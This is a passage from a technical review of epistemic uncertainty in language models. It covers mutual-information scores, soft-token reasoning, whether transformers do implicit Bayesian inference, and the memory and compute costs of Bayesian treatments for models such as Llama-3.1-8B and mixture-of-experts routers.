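On MATH500, TokUR's sums improve on the summed log-likelihood by about one percentage point. The paper's main comparison shows an improvement of 25 points because it uses the average log-likelihood instead. Most of the signal in the sums comes from length, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. Once length is averaged out, mutual information seems to add some signal on MATH500 and DeepScaleR, but not on GSM8K.

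It also helped choose among 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, with 28.3% accuracy compared with 26.4% for log-likelihood. But it did badly on a test of factual accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Keeping the half of the responses with the lowest mutual information gave a precision of 45%, below the 52% for all responses, while keeping the half with the lowest expected entropy gave 62%. Epistemic uncertainty should be most useful when the model lacks facts, so this result suggests that random changes to queries and keys approximate a posterior poorly.

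*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) replaces the random changes with several LoRA adapters on a shared base model and treats them as posterior samples. It also gives every adapter equal weight at each token, regardless of the preceding tokens. The score for a response is the average mutual information over the 7% of tokens where it is highest, so long stretches of predictable text have little effect.

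*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to the embeddings of earlier tokens and measures how much each later token's probability varies. One draw of noise covers the whole text. Tokens with a high variance are more likely than function words such as "at" to carry information from earlier steps of the reasoning. The variance measures how sensitive a token is to the earlier text, not uncertainty about the weights.

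Similar questions arise for AI agents, which act, observe the result and act again. *UProp* (2025) studies how uncertainty passes from an agent's earlier decisions to its later ones. It models each decision as a sample that depends on all earlier decisions and observations. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the uncertainty is about which decision the model will sample.

### Feeding back a mixture of words

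Another approach keeps the next-word distribution that ordinary generation throws away. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) have the model reason without choosing words. At each step they feed back the average of all the token embeddings $e_k$, each weighted by its probability $p_k$:

$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

The model returns to ordinary tokens for its final answer. In practice, the method keeps only the likelier tokens in the mixture. Ideally, one would follow every possible next token separately and average the results, and the method replaces this with a single run on the average embedding:

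$$\sum_k p_k\, p(\text{answer} \mid x, e_k) \approx p\Big(\text{answer} \,\Big|\, x, \sum_k p_k e_k\Big)$$

The two sides are equal if the answer's probability is a linear function of the embedding, which a transformer does not guarantee.

Even a perfect mixture would carry uncertainty about the next word, not about the weights. Models A and B from the earlier example have the same average probabilities, so they produce the same mixed embedding, and the difference between them disappears.

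Test results are mixed on whether Soft Thinking helps. Zhang, He and colleagues used it to raise the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four sets of maths and science questions, with 12% fewer tokens. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B and two other 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower with Soft Thinking than with ordinary sampling. Given a mixture of tokens, the models nearly always made the same next prediction as they would have made from the most likely token alone. Adding random noise to the mixture gave better results than either plain Soft Thinking or ordinary reasoning.

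Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, replaced individual mixtures in QwQ-32B with their most likely token and found that the activations barely changed. This is partly because the mixtures held little uncertainty to begin with. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%.

Balanced mixtures are a harder test. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, mixed words such as "blood", "grass" and "sky" in proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%, then asked the model what colour the result was. The model gave red a probability of 99.5%. Backour also scored how well mixtures of two words survived to the last layer, with 1 for exact preservation and 0 for a sudden switch from one word to the other. The score fell with model size, from 0.63 in a Qwen3.5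 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.13 in one with 27 billion. Untrained networks with the same designs scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes much of the loss.

The output softmax would distort the mixture even if every layer preserved it. Suppose word A makes the model choose A again with probability 0.99, and word B makes it choose A with probability 0.01. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B should give A a probability of 0.598, but mixing the logits in those proportions and then applying softmax gives 0.71. Feeding the new mixture back in gives 0.88, and repeating this gives 0.97. When the two words lead to more similar predictions, the mixture instead drifts towards an even split. Backour found that real models were mostly in the first situation, where small differences grow.

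Training can change this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of a mixture of embeddings. Removing the hidden-state steps lowered accuracy on a logic puzzle by at most one percentage point in pretrained models fine-tuned this way, but from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simpler version of the puzzle. The hidden states of the model trained from scratch also showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once.

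*Mixture of Inputs*, the method of Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, picks a token as usual and then blends its embedding with those of the alternatives. The share of token $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{H p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\, y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, $\beta$ is a setting, and $H$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value. Zhuang and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, with the model's output as the prior and the chosen token as an observation. However, the model drew that token from its own output, so it provides no new information about the world, and the posterior concerns the mixing shares instead of the network's weights.

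The blend also gives very little weight to the alternatives. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even choice between two tokens has an $H$ of only about 0.06, so at $\beta = 1$ the chosen token gets 98.5% of the weight.

Across four models with 27 to 49 billion parameters and four benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Feeding back the plain mixture usually lowered accuracy. For QwQ-32B, it fell from 72.9% to 61.0%. On two of the benchmarks, the reported result was the best of up to 72 combinations of settings for the method, compared with 12 for ordinary sampling, which may explain some of the gain.

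*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason with mixtures that had added noise. The best results came from training with mixtures and then generating ordinary tokens.

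## Does a transformer already do Bayesian inference without carrying distributions?

A network can output a correct posterior predictive even if each of its weights and activations has a single value. If language models already did this, there would be little reason to pass variances through their layers. A proof supports the idea, as does good experimental evidence from small transformers. However, this posterior is over an unknown task that the prompt gives evidence about, and it treats the network's own weights as known.

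### Training a network to output the posterior predictive

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from a large number of simulated datasets:

1. Draw a task $t$ from a prior. The task could be a coin's probability of heads, or a curve to fit.
2. Use the task to generate a dataset $D$ and one further input $x$ with its output $y$.
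3. Give the network $D$ and $x$, but not $t$ or $y$, and have it output a distribution $q(y \mid x, D)$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the log loss, $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$, and start again with a new task.

The best possible output is the posterior predictive, with the task in the role that the weights had earlier:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt$$

To see why, take all the simulated cases in which the network receives the same $D$ and $x$. Different tasks produced them, in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so their outputs follow $p(y \mid x, D)$. The average loss is then

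$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Big[H\big[p(\cdot \mid x, D)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\Big]$$

The first term does not depend on the network, and the second is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. Training therefore pushes the network's predictions towards the posterior predictive, although nobody computes the posterior over tasks.

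Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is available, and the network's means and confidence intervals nearly matched the correct ones. They also made some settings of the Gaussian process unknown, which leaves no exact formula. The network came closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard approximations did, and it was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, not counting its training.

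### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

After two heads in three tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5, or 0.6. A network can learn this from simulated coins because 60% of the coins that give two heads in their first three tosses give heads on the fourth. It only has to count heads and tosses, which requires no variances.

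As with models A and B earlier, only a joint prediction shows how much doubt remains. The probability of heads is 0.5 both before any tosses and after 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses. But the probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 before any tosses and almost exactly 1/4 after 2,000.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered a whole posterior from a transformer's generated continuations. They trained the transformer on sequences of ones and zeros from simulated coins, gave it a sequence with 5 ones and 27 zeros, and had it continue that sequence many times. The shares of ones in the completed sequences closely followed the correct posterior, a Beta(6, 28) distribution with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. When the prompt was empty, the shares followed the uniform prior.

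So a network with fixed weights can represent all the uncertainty about the coin, but extracting it requires generating many continuations of the data. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that these continuations often have to be much longer than the original data, and that the model has to generate their tokens one at a time.

### From simulated tasks to language

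Ordinary pretraining has some similarity to this procedure. Each document has its own subject, author and format, and a model that infers them from the opening will predict the rest better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. On this account, every document has a hidden concept $c$, and the model's prediction averages over concepts:

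$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

If a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", most of the probability goes to concepts in which a verdict follows a review. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same approach to current language models.

The theory depends on strong assumptions. According to *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024), these include data from hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states), a discrete set of concepts and an almost infinite number of examples. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result does not show that arbitrary natural-language prompts lead to Bayesian inference.

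Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on a small synthetic dataset. Both learned from examples in the prompt. But their predictions depended on the order of the examples, and on some prompts they did better with no examples.

### Testing whether order matters

For a coin, the order of past tosses is irrelevant. Bayesian predictions for such data have what statisticians call the martingale property, meaning that the prediction for the next observation is also the prediction for any later one:

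$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

After two heads in three tosses, the fourth toss has a 0.6 probability of heads. If the fourth toss is heads, the probability of heads on the fifth rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, that probability falls to 3/6. The weighted average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as the probability for the fourth toss. If a model's average prediction drifts as it generates imaginary tosses, the prediction has changed without any new evidence.

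In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They generated many continuations of each prompt and checked whether averages and covariances stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian model.

| Data in the prompt | Generated observations | Result |
|---|---|---|
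| 50 coin tosses | 25 | Mostly within the range, but GPT-4 often outside |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 | More frequent departures |
| 100 numbers from a normal distribution | 50 | Clear departures for all models except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses of 80 patients | 40 | Departures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models shown |

They also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin fell as the prompt grew. It fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

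Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long coin sequences are the weakest evidence, because small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps, so the researchers mostly used short continuations. The failures on short sequences of numbers are stronger evidence, because errors have fewer steps in which to build up.

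A model can also fail the test while following Bayes' rule, if its prior allows for patterns. After heads, tails, heads, tails, someone who thinks the tosses may alternate should predict heads next and tails after that. Order usually matters in text, so a language model has good reason to expect patterns. But that prior is a poor fit for patients in a clinical trial, and the model's predictions about them would still be unreliable.

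*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that these failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and proposes using extra code length to measure how far a model departs from it. One cause of the departure is that language models use token positions. The PFNs of Müller and colleagues have no position vectors, so reordering the dataset cannot change their predictions.

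### Small transformers with known answers

Real text has no known posterior to compare a model's predictions with. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known posteriors. For two of the tasks, they measured the average gap between the entropy of the model's prediction and the correct entropy.

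In the first task, a random rule paired each of 20 inputs with a different output. Once the model has seen some pairs, the unused outputs are equally likely. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible rules. But the task only requires tracking which outputs have appeared, and an LSTM did almost as well.

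The second, harder task simulated a system that moved at random between five hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing five symbols. The prompt stated all the probabilities, and the model had to update its predictions as symbols arrived. Its error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits over the training length, about 650 times as large, so the 0.000075-bit figure depends on the exact setup. The LSTM's error was 0.41 bits.

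A third transformer predicted outputs from a linear equation with three unknown coefficients. Its average KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for a feed-forward network of the same size. The fourth task, retrieving stored pairs, tested memory more than the weighing of evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In the pairing task, the first layer gave different inputs nearly perpendicular keys, and later layers concentrated attention on the remaining possibilities. The attention outputs then lay along a curve, ordered by the entropy of the correct prediction. Activations that are single values rather than distributions can therefore encode how uncertain a prediction should be. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) gives a partly conjectural explanation of why training produces this arrangement.

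A harder test requires the model to infer which kind of rule produced a sequence. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) generated half of their sequences from a structured rule and half from a random pairing. One structured rule shifted each of 16 symbols by the same amount, wrapping round at the end. Three pairs that fit a shift are 15 × 14 = 210 times as likely under a shift as under a random pairing, so seeing them raises the probability of a shift from 0.5 to 210/211, or about 0.995.

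The table shows the entropy errors, in bits, of transformers with 2.8 million parameters. In the last column, the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. For shifts, a header gave the symbols' new order.

| Structured rule | Fixed symbols | Changing symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols swap in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Add a constant (a shift) | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
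| Multiply, then add | 1.11 | – |

Larger networks did not fix the failures. A network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits on shifts with changing symbols, and one with 25 million parameters had an error of 1.12 bits on the rule that multiplies and then adds. The proof behind PFNs identifies the best predictor, but in these cases training did not find it. The failed networks still output ordinary-looking probabilities, with nothing to mark them as wrong.

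### Pretrained and deployed models

The evidence is weaker for models trained on real text. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave five open models prompts with up to eight words labelled positive or negative, followed by another word to label. The average entropy error, measured against a reference calculation, ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These figures are hard to interpret because the reference calculation treats labels rather like coin tosses, whereas the models already associate "happy" with a positive meaning.

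The researchers also removed the direction in the value vectors that best tracked entropy at five layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The correlation between that direction and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but calibration changed by less than 1%. A hidden-state classifier might use such a direction to estimate the model's uncertainty, even though the model's predictions hardly depended on it.

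Dalal and colleagues tried their symbol-swapping task on five deployed models. Errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 bits for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.011 bits for their own small transformer. They had to estimate the entropies from 20 sampled answers or the five most likely tokens, so they treat the gap as approximate. A more serious problem is that the models were told only that the function was one-to-one, not that half the functions swapped symbols in pairs, so they were judged against a posterior that depends on a prior they were never given.

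Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided this problem by fixing the prior. In one of their tests, a model starts with a given distribution over invented classes of protein, chooses experiments and updates the distribution after each result. They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent. If a model gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, someone betting at those probabilities would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1.

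The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models calculated exact posteriors and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Current systems can therefore do Bayesian calculations well by working through the steps or running a program, but this doesn't show that a model's ordinary next-word probabilities average over hypotheses.

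### What the argument leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not claim a posterior over the network's weights, and the coin example shows why the difference matters. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads is equally likely, so a run of 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses has a probability of 1/1,001. A training set of 1,000 such sequences would contain about one like it. The right prediction for the next toss is 1,001/1,002, but the network has to extrapolate from very little data, and a second training run might extrapolate differently. A posterior over the weights is meant to represent this uncertainty, which neither network's output alone would show.

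Müller and colleagues did include uncertain weights in some experiments. They generated their simulated tasks with small two-layer neural networks, and the PFN learned to average over the weights of those networks. The PFN's own weights still had single values. To do the same for a language model, researchers would have to simulate many complete training corpora and give each one to another network as input.

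The argument also doesn't guarantee good predictions on inputs unlike the training data. The proof covers only datasets that the prior could have produced, and even for those, a bad prior gives bad predictions. If every training coin had a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the exact posterior predictive probability of heads would never exceed 0.6, even after 1,000 heads in a row. A posterior over the weights might not help much, since every plausible setting of the weights could produce the same limit.

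The training distribution also doesn't always determine which posterior a network uses. Earlier studies trained transformers on a limited set of tasks drawn from a broader family. The predictions matched Bayesian inference with a prior over only those tasks when there were few of them, but with a prior over the whole family when there were more, even though the narrower prior would have given a lower training loss. Aswadi and colleagues found the same switch in the posteriors they recovered. The switch probably helps with new tasks, but it departs from the posterior predictive that the proof describes.

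### Could broad training make the gap small?

Defenders can reply that a language model's training text is so varied that a posterior over the weights would add little. In the village church example, pretraining text keeps introducing villages that are new to the model, and the log loss penalizes confident guesses about their churches. The model can therefore learn to spread its probability over many possible years whenever a place is obscure. This would give sensible uncertainty about a missing fact without a distribution over the weights.

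*Universal priors* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It trained a transformer on a mixture of priors for a statistical estimation problem. Where the exact Bayesian estimate was computable, the transformer's answer was very close to it.

A wide mixture also adds little to the loss. If there are $N$ equally likely tasks, the right one starts with a probability of $1/N$, so ideal Bayesian prediction loses at most $\log N$ in total compared with knowing the task. Spread over a prompt of $\tau$ tokens, the extra loss is at most

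$$\frac{\log N}{\tau}$$

per token. With 1,000 tokens, this comes to 0.014 nats for a million tasks and 0.028 for a trillion. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of this form. But the analysis it describes has a separate term for the error in learning the mixture itself, which is where doubt about the weights belongs. A longer prompt does not remove that error.

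Researchers could measure the remainder by training several copies of a model, each with different initial weights and on a different random sample of documents from the same mixture. Changing only the initial weights would miss the uncertainty that comes from limited data. They would then compute the mutual information from the first section on new text, with the copies in place of posterior samples. If the reply is right, this mutual information should be a small part of the total entropy, shrink as the mixture grows, and stay small for rare facts and for kinds of text that no copy saw in training. Averaging the copies' predictions should also barely improve the NLL.

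Averaging helped considerably in Malinin and Gales's speech-recognition experiments. But those networks learned from far narrower data than a language model does, so the remainder could be much smaller in a large model. The test would also have to measure how often the copies are wrong, because mutual information doesn't reflect errors that all the copies share.

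## What would a full treatment cost in a large model?

Experiments so far have used small models or covered only parts of larger ones, partly because of the memory and computing time a full treatment would need. We can calculate both for an example.

We use Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as an example. It has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and token vectors of 4,096 numbers. We assume that it processes 8,192 tokens and stores each number in 2 bytes, and we take any other details from the model's settings.

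### The memory arithmetic

With $L$ tokens and width $d$, one layer's output has $Ld$ numbers.

| What the program stores | How many numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's activations | $Ld = 3.4 \times 10^7$ | 67 MB |
| The same with variances | $2Ld$ | 134 MB |
| Covariances within each token | $Ld^2 = 1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 275 GB |
| Covariances between all tokens | $(Ld)^2 = 1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 2.25 million GB |
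| The weights | $8 \times 10^9$ | 16 GB |
| The weights with variances | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 32 GB |
| Full covariance of the weights | $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 128 billion GB |

Covariance matrices are symmetric, so a program could store about half of each, but this hardly helps. The covariances between all tokens in a single layer would fill 28,000 chips that each have 80 GB of memory.

Wieczorek and colleagues estimated the thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold increase for an image transformer with 196 tokens and a width of 768. In the language model, storing covariances within each token multiplies the memory by 4,096, and storing covariances between all tokens multiplies it by 34 million.

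A program can discard most of a layer's activations once it has computed the next layer, but it has to keep the cached keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has eight sets of keys and values in each layer, with 128 numbers per vector, so each token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 131\ \text{kB}$$

This key-value cache takes 1.07 GB at 8,192 tokens and 17 GB at the model's limit of 131,072. Storing a variance for each cached number would double both figures. Storing the covariances among the 2,048 cached numbers of each token in each layer would take 2.2 TB at 8,192 tokens.

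Full covariances also need far more computation. A linear layer turns a covariance $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$. For a square matrix of width 4,096, this takes 8,192 times as many multiplications as the ordinary product $Wx$. If the posterior has full covariances too, the number of operations grows with the square of the input width times the square of the output width, according to Li and colleagues. For the same matrix, that is about 17 million times as many as $Wx$ needs.

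The diagonal version needs much less memory. The weights, the cache and their variances take about 34 GB, which fits on one 80 GB chip. Ten Monte Carlo samples run side by side would also fit, at about 43 GB, because a program can regenerate each sample's weights from a random seed and store only the means, the variances and ten caches.

### Comparing the approaches

The next table applies these figures to the main approaches. The extra memory includes the key-value caches and, for methods that use sampling, is calculated for ten samples run in parallel.

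| Approach | Forward passes | Extra memory | What stays fixed | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling, diagonal posterior | One per sample | 26 GB | Nothing | GPT-2, 773 million parameters |
| Ensemble of ten models | 10 | 154 GB | Nothing | 14 billion, but with ten adapters on one shared model |
| Adapter posterior | One per sample | 10 GB | All the pretrained weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
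| Last-layer posterior | 1 | 1.1 GB | Everything before the last layer | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion |
| Diagonal variance propagation | 1, taking up to 3 times as long | 17 GB | Attention weights | GPT-2, 124 million, last four blocks only |
| Activation-space method (GAPA) | 1 | 0.8 GB or more per chosen layer | All the weights, and the attention weights | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion |

Caches take up nearly all of the adapter posterior's 10 GB, and the distribution itself is tiny. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) needed only 2,064 extra parameters to apply their ScalaBL method to the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with over 5 million for BLoB. In tests with single-token answers, a program can also run the samples one after another and keep only one cache at a time. Samplawski and colleagues found in their adapter benchmark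 that this holds peak memory at the level of a single adapter for every method except Laplace.

An ensemble of adapters also takes more training, because each adapter is fine-tuned separately, while an adapter posterior needs only one fine-tuning run. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports that its method's peak training memory was 1.003 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 3 times for an ensemble.

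A method that needs ten passes does not always take ten times as long. When a chip generates one reply at a time, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory. Ten adapter samples share the same 16 GB of pretrained weights, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all ten, and the reply may take only slightly longer. A busy service already shares each reading of the weights among many users, so drawing ten samples per user would reduce the number of replies it can produce by nearly a factor of ten.

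GAPA's 100,000 stored vectors, at 4,096 numbers each, take 0.8 GB per layer, or 26 GB for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors from inside the model's feed-forward parts have 14,336 numbers each, so storing the same number of vectors would take 92 GB across all layers.

### Is the last layer enough?

A last-layer posterior adds very little computation. With a diagonal posterior and a known final activation vector $h$, the linear-layer rule gives the logit for word $i$ a variance of

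$$\sigma_i^2 = \sum_j \sigma_{W_{ij}}^2 h_j^2$$

Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix has 525 million weights, so this calculation adds about 7% to the multiplications for each generated token, not counting those in attention. The layers below the output matrix run once, with a single cache.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compared two linearised versions of the smallest GPT-2, one using all the weights and one using only the last layer. The last-layer version was ten times as fast and used 3.5 times less memory, with no statistically significant difference on the paper's uncertainty measure. The paper's theoretical analysis of networks with random initial weights found no conditions under which restricting the approximation to the last layer made the fit worse. The paper suggests that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features to make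 predictions, not from the features themselves.

Random networks, which have not learned anything, are limited evidence for that conclusion. In a trained language model, much of the retrieval of facts, such as the date of a village church, happens in the lower layers. If training left the weights in those layers poorly determined, another plausible set of weights could give the last layer a different $h$, and a posterior over only the last layer cannot represent this. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same objection, citing a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues in which dropout in the last layer improved on an ordinary network but gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of an ensemble.

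Treating only the last layer is still difficult when the vocabulary is large. A full covariance for Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix would have $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ entries, so a method needs a diagonal covariance or some other simplification. Bergna and colleagues describe last-layer methods as prohibitive for language models with large vocabularies.

### Fused attention programs

Attention over 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million attention weights for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so storing these tables would take 4.3 GB per layer. Programs such as FlashAttention avoid this by working through the table in small blocks and keeping only running sums. They are fused kernels, meaning they combine several operations into one program, and they return the weighted average of the values but not the attention weights.

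The fixed-weight rule needs the squares of the attention weights. Bergna and colleagues suggested a modified FlashAttention for this, but a little algebra shows that the ordinary kernel is enough. Squaring an exponential is the same as doubling its exponent, so

$$\sum_s a_{ts}^2\,\sigma_{v_s}^2 = \frac{Z_2}{Z_1^2}\sum_s b_{ts}\,\sigma_{v_s}^2, \qquad b_{ts} = \frac{\exp(2e_{ts})}{Z_2}$$

where $Z_1 = \sum_s \exp(e_{ts})$ and $Z_2 = \sum_s \exp(2e_{ts})$. The $b_{ts}$ are ordinary attention weights for scores twice as large. A program can therefore call the same kernel a second time, with doubled scores and with variances in place of the values. FlashAttention already saves the logarithms of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for use in training.

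For example, doubling the scores changes attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and $Z_2/Z_1^2$ is 0.54. If every value has a variance of 1, the output variance is 0.54, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

The second call roughly doubles the time spent on attention but needs no large table. Rules that let the scores vary need a custom kernel, because each score has its own variance. That kernel can also compute the sums block by block, so writing it takes programming but no new approximation.

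The earlier remedy for errors that tokens share through $W_V$ was to average the inputs before applying that matrix, which takes more computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averaging step would take 32 times as many multiplications as it does when $W_V$ is applied first.

### Weights stored in a few bits

Developers often save memory by quantising a model's weights, which means rounding each one to a value from a small set. With 4 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB instead of 16. Adding a 16-bit variance for every weight would then multiply the memory by five instead of two. The variances could be rounded too, or a group of weights could share one variance, but sharing would lose some of the differences between well-determined and poorly determined weights.

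Rounding also interferes with sampling. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart and a weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.001. A sample has to move more than 0.005, or five standard deviations, before it rounds to a different value. This happens less than once in a million draws, so almost every sample would have the same value for that weight. The program therefore has to add the noise at higher precision, after converting the stored weight back to an ordinary number. The original rounding also introduces a typical error of about 0.003, three times the posterior's standard deviation.

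Variance propagation avoids the sampling problem because it never samples weights. But a posterior fitted before quantisation is centred on the original weights, so developers might need to refit any calibration factors for the quantised model.

Adapter posteriors work more easily with quantised models because the random weights are separate from the quantised ones. The BLoB experiments used 8 bits for the pretrained weights, while the ScalaBL experiments of Samplawski and colleagues used 16 bits for the pretrained weights and 32 for the learned ones. But Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80 GB chip with the 32-billion-parameter model, even with the pretrained weights in 8 bits.

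### Choosing between experts

Many large models replace the feed-forward part of a layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every open model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking of language models, used this mixture-of-experts design.

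If $p_i$ is the router's share for expert $E_i$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} p_i\, E_i(u), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(uW_r)$$

The choice of the top $K$ experts changes abruptly, so a tangent cannot represent it. Suppose a layer runs only the higher-scoring of two experts and uses its output at full weight. The first expert outputs +1 and the second outputs −1. The first expert's score leads by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A small change in the lead leaves the output at +1, so the slope is zero and the delta method gives a variance of 0. But the second expert scores higher 31% of the time, so the output has a variance of 0.85.

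Li and Wicker tested how easily real routers switch experts by adding random noise to the input embeddings of Qwen-MoE. They measured the overlap between the original and new choices as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.94 with noise of 0.001, 0.61 with 0.005 and 0.53 with 0.010. For comparison, replacing one expert in a layer that picks four gives an overlap of 0.6. The test shows that routing is sensitive, but it doesn't measure how much routing would vary under plausible weights, because the noise doesn't come from a posterior.

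Their remedy puts a distribution over the router's scores:

1. A small network reads the token's activations and predicts a mean and a full covariance for the scores. This is affordable because there are at most 64 experts.
2. The program draws several sets of scores (35 in the cost estimates), applies softmax to each and averages the results.
3. It runs the experts with the highest average shares.

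The researchers fine-tuned three models with this method on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the ECE.

| Method | Granite-MoE | Qwen-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | 25.2% | 12.7% | 16.8% |
| Dropout in the router | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Distribution over scores | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.4% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the method added about 1% to both memory and computation on Granite-MoE. The largest model tested, DeepSeek-MoE, has 16 billion parameters. The main comparison applies temperature scaling to the router rather than the output, so it doesn't show whether the new router beats ordinary temperature scaling, which has matched or beaten many Bayesian methods elsewhere. Simple dropout in the router also produced most of the improvement on Granite-MoE.

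This method also doesn't carry uncertainty about routing to the next layer. It averages before choosing experts, so only one set of experts and one output vector remain. Li and Wicker acknowledge that this introduces a bias, which they accept to keep the number of experts small. The variance of the scores can still be used as a separate signal. On Granite-MoE, it distinguished unfamiliar questions from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of an ordinary router's shares.

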